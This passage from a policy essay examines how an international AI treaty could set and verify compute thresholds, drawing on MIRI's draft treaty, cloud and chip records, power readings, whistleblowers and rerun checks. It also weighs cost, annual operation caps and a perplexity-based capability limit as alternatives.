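A threshold can also move with the largest known training run. Kumar and Manning find that the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest stays roughly constant, at a median of 14 to 16 a year, though the 90% ranges run from 6 to 35. That would make a regulator's workload predictable, so a moving threshold is useful for deciding who must report. It works much less well in a treaty, because the line would depend on a figure that one developer reports, and a firm could raise it for everybody by exaggerating its largest run. Nor is it useful for deciding what to forbid, because if the treaty bans training above the line, the largest legal run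 can never grow and the line stays where it started.

Regular expert review can take account of all this if somebody has the power to act on it. Under MIRI's draft, a technical body proposes changes, and its head can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk. An immediate change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The Council's only initial members are the United States and China, and each has a veto.

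Suppose a Chinese laboratory finds a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of seven. The head of the technical body lowers the ban's threshold from 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^23 that day, and China vetoes the change a month later. The veto lets the country with the most to gain from the old limit restore it. A better default would keep an emergency reduction in force until both members agreed to lift it. The EU's procedure is somewhat similar, since the Commission's change to its threshold takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Rivals might refuse such a rule because it gives the technical body power over them. They would probably accept it more readily if the body could lower a limit only by a set amount, such as a factor of three a year.

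### Checking a declared total

No single check is enough on its own.

| Check | Failed runs | Synthetic data | Reinforcement learning attempts | Training a teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing the two estimates | As unexplained chip-hours | As unexplained chip-hours | As unexplained chip-hours | Only if it used the same chips |
| Itemised reports | If declared | If declared | If declared | If declared |
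| Cloud and chip records | As chip use | As chip use | As chip use | As chip use |
| Performance against declared compute | No | As a hint | As a hint | As a hint |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Power readings | As operations | As operations | As operations | As operations |
| Rerunning declared work | If declared | If declared | If declared | If declared |

Comparing the architecture estimate with the hardware estimate can reveal work that the developer left out. If the architecture formula gives 9 × 10^23 FLOP and the chip-hours give 3 × 10^24, something else ran on those chips. But the two methods differ by a factor of about 1.4 even for honest developers, so a developer could hide 30% of its compute without the gap looking unusual. Inspectors would also have to measure utilisation themselves instead of relying on the developer's figure.

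Itemised reports, which Casper and colleagues propose for domestic rules, would be useful in a treaty because they commit a developer to specific statements, though they prove nothing on their own. If a report lists 2 × 10^23 FLOP for synthetic data and an inspector finds records of twice that, the developer has made a false declaration. Without the list, the developer could argue that it had read the counting rule differently.

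Records from cloud firms and chip owners show how many chips were used and for how long, but not what they were used for. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had computing capacity equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, which it used both for research and training and to serve around a billion people. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, that capacity performs 10^24 operations in about 25 minutes, so a banned run of that size could be smaller than the rounding error in a monthly total.

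Scher and colleagues suggest separating training from other uses by limiting the speed of the connections between chips, because training requires much faster connections than running a finished model. But generating synthetic data, producing attempts for reinforcement learning and collecting a teacher model's answers all consist of running a model, so the limit would not prevent them. Counting rules differ most on how to treat these three activities.

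A model that performs far better than its declared compute suggests is a reason to ask questions. It may have learned from a strong teacher model or from a lot of unreported synthetic data, or it may just be well designed. Estimates of compute from benchmark scores are too rough to support an accusation. Grok 4, for example, used more compute than its rivals without clearly beating them.

Whistleblowers are the only source in the table who can explain why a developer did something. An engineer may know that a "failed experiment" was really a candidate for release, or that a firm published its synthetic data only to get an exemption. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that prevent such reports and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so to hide a large project, many people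 who could find work elsewhere would have to keep quiet. But informing is far more dangerous in some countries than in others, and a government that expects more leaks from its own side than from its rival's may think this puts it at a disadvantage.

Inspectors could also estimate operations without seeing a developer's code. In a small experiment on two older NVIDIA chips, a researcher did this for 88 simulated training jobs. Power readings alone gave a median error of about 13%, and a small neural network that also used memory and network traffic reduced it to about 10%. When the researcher designed jobs to deceive the method, the median error rose to about 25%, and the worst job appeared 41% smaller than it was. With an error that large, a run of 1.69 × 10^24 FLOP would be estimated at 10^24. The method has not been tried on anything like a real cluster of 100,000 chips, and although it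 measures how much work the chips did, it does not identify which model the work was for.

Rerunning part of a declared job is a stricter check. The inspectors take a saved copy of the model, repeat the next steps with the declared code and data, and check that they get the next saved copy. This can confirm that a declared item is genuine, but it can't find one the developer never declared.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected secret sites with 24 hours' notice. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, 16,384 chips would perform 10^24 operations in about 42 hours, so inspectors would usually be looking for traces of a finished run. A more basic flaw is that the Executive Council must agree unanimously to each inspection, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites.

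Monitoring built into chips might eventually replace some of this. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop a version that could withstand covert tampering by a capable state. Until then, they want data centres to have inspectors and to switch off any chips that nobody can verify.

### What a training total misses

Even a perfectly verified count measures only training compute. Users can get better results from the same model without adding to that count by letting it compute for longer on each question, giving it tools such as a web browser or a program for running code, or having many copies work together.

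In her 2024 essay on compute thresholds, Sara Hooker makes this part of a broader objection. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that people who set thresholds assume they can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Heim and Koessler, whose defence of thresholds Kumar and Manning cite, make the more modest claim that compute is a first filter for picking out models to examine more closely. The two positions are compatible when a threshold only triggers tests, because testing a harmless model above the line just wastes some effort, and regulators can look for dangerous models below it by other means. Hooker's objection is much stronger against a ban, because no examination follows and the law would prohibit harmless models above the line and allow dangerous ones below it.

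Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities, but note that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. Their draft treaty allows existing models to keep running, partly because in August 2025 it seemed that using them could not speed up the creation of superintelligence much. Models have become much more capable since then, so anyone drafting a treaty now would have to reconsider that assumption, and perhaps control use as well as training.

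One alternative measure is cost, which includes spending on human-written data and expert staff that a count of operations leaves out. Cost would be very hard to verify between states, because a government can supply chips and electricity below the market price and wages differ between countries. Even DeepSeek's well-known cost figure for V3 is based on an assumed rental price.

A treaty could avoid many of the disputes over counting by limiting the total operations each firm performs in a year. It would then not matter whether a run failed or which model a teacher model was used to train. Governments could check this total from chip records, which are the easiest evidence to get. But the rule would treat a company that uses its chips to serve a billion customers the same as one that uses as many chips to train a single enormous model. The treaty would also have to cover government laboratories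 and groups of small firms, or the work would move to them.

The third option is to measure capability. The EU can already place a model in its upper tier based on its capability, and *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the EU could do this for ESM3, a protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's compute threshold. A treaty limit based on capability would need a test that rival states accepted.

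In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as a shared measure for industry-wide limits on AI models (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

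Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. A limit would forbid perplexity below some value.

If a treaty set its threshold on perplexity, inspectors could measure the finished model and would not need to know about failed runs, teacher models or synthetic data. A developer could not avoid the threshold by using an algorithm that achieved the same result with fewer operations. Inspectors would still need a secret set of test texts, and they would have to correct for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

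Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. His figures show that GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, which supports the first objection. A developer could also game the limit by training a model to predict ordinary text slightly worse without making it any less able to write code. A perplexity limit would therefore have much the same weakness as a rule that counts only parameter updates. It could still work alongside a compute limit, because a developer would find it harder to get around both.

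### Using developers' knowledge in the drafting

Treaty drafters need developers' help for the reasons given earlier, but the choice of counting rule can determine whether a model is above or below a threshold. In an international negotiation, each side will also suspect that the other's companies wrote the exemptions. Four procedures would help.

Putting the counting rules in a technical annex would let the parties revise them without renegotiating the treaty. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons is a precedent, since it left the details of inspections to agreements between each country and the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIRI's draft also leaves many definitions to annexes. However, a series of technical exemptions could leave the treaty restricting very little. To prevent this, the main text should state the purpose of the count, and the annex should justify each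 exemption and estimate how many operations it removes from the count for different kinds of developer.

The drafters should publish every submission under the name of the organisation that made it and disclose that organisation's financial interests. The EU's consultation received an unsigned industry paper with detailed comments, and the Frontier Model Forum credits its principles to experts it doesn't name. Developers could still give the underlying figures in confidence. If a company says that discarded synthetic data is too small to matter, the drafters should see its records, and the public should at least know which company made the claim.

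The drafters could test the wording with trial counts, in which several bodies apply the draft rule separately to the same records. These bodies might include the developer, a technical agency from each rival state and a university group. Their totals should agree within the permitted margin. If one group reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another 1.15 × 10^25, the drafters can find the sentence that the groups read differently and rewrite it before the rule applies to anyone's model. Meta's figures for Llama are good enough to test the arithmetic, but not the disputed items. Open developers such as the Allen Institute for AI could provide fuller records without exposing commercial secrets. Their models are small, so the drafters would also need at least one trial on a frontier model, carried out on the developer's premises.

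A standing review body could re-examine the annex each year and after any major change in training methods. Developers would give evidence but have no vote, and members would hold no shares in AI companies. Former employees of these companies should be able to join after a waiting period of about two years, because few people outside the industry have ever managed a large training run. Part of their knowledge would be out of date by then, but some would still be useful. The body could also let each exemption expire after a fixed time, so that the firms that benefit from it would have to justify it again with new figures.
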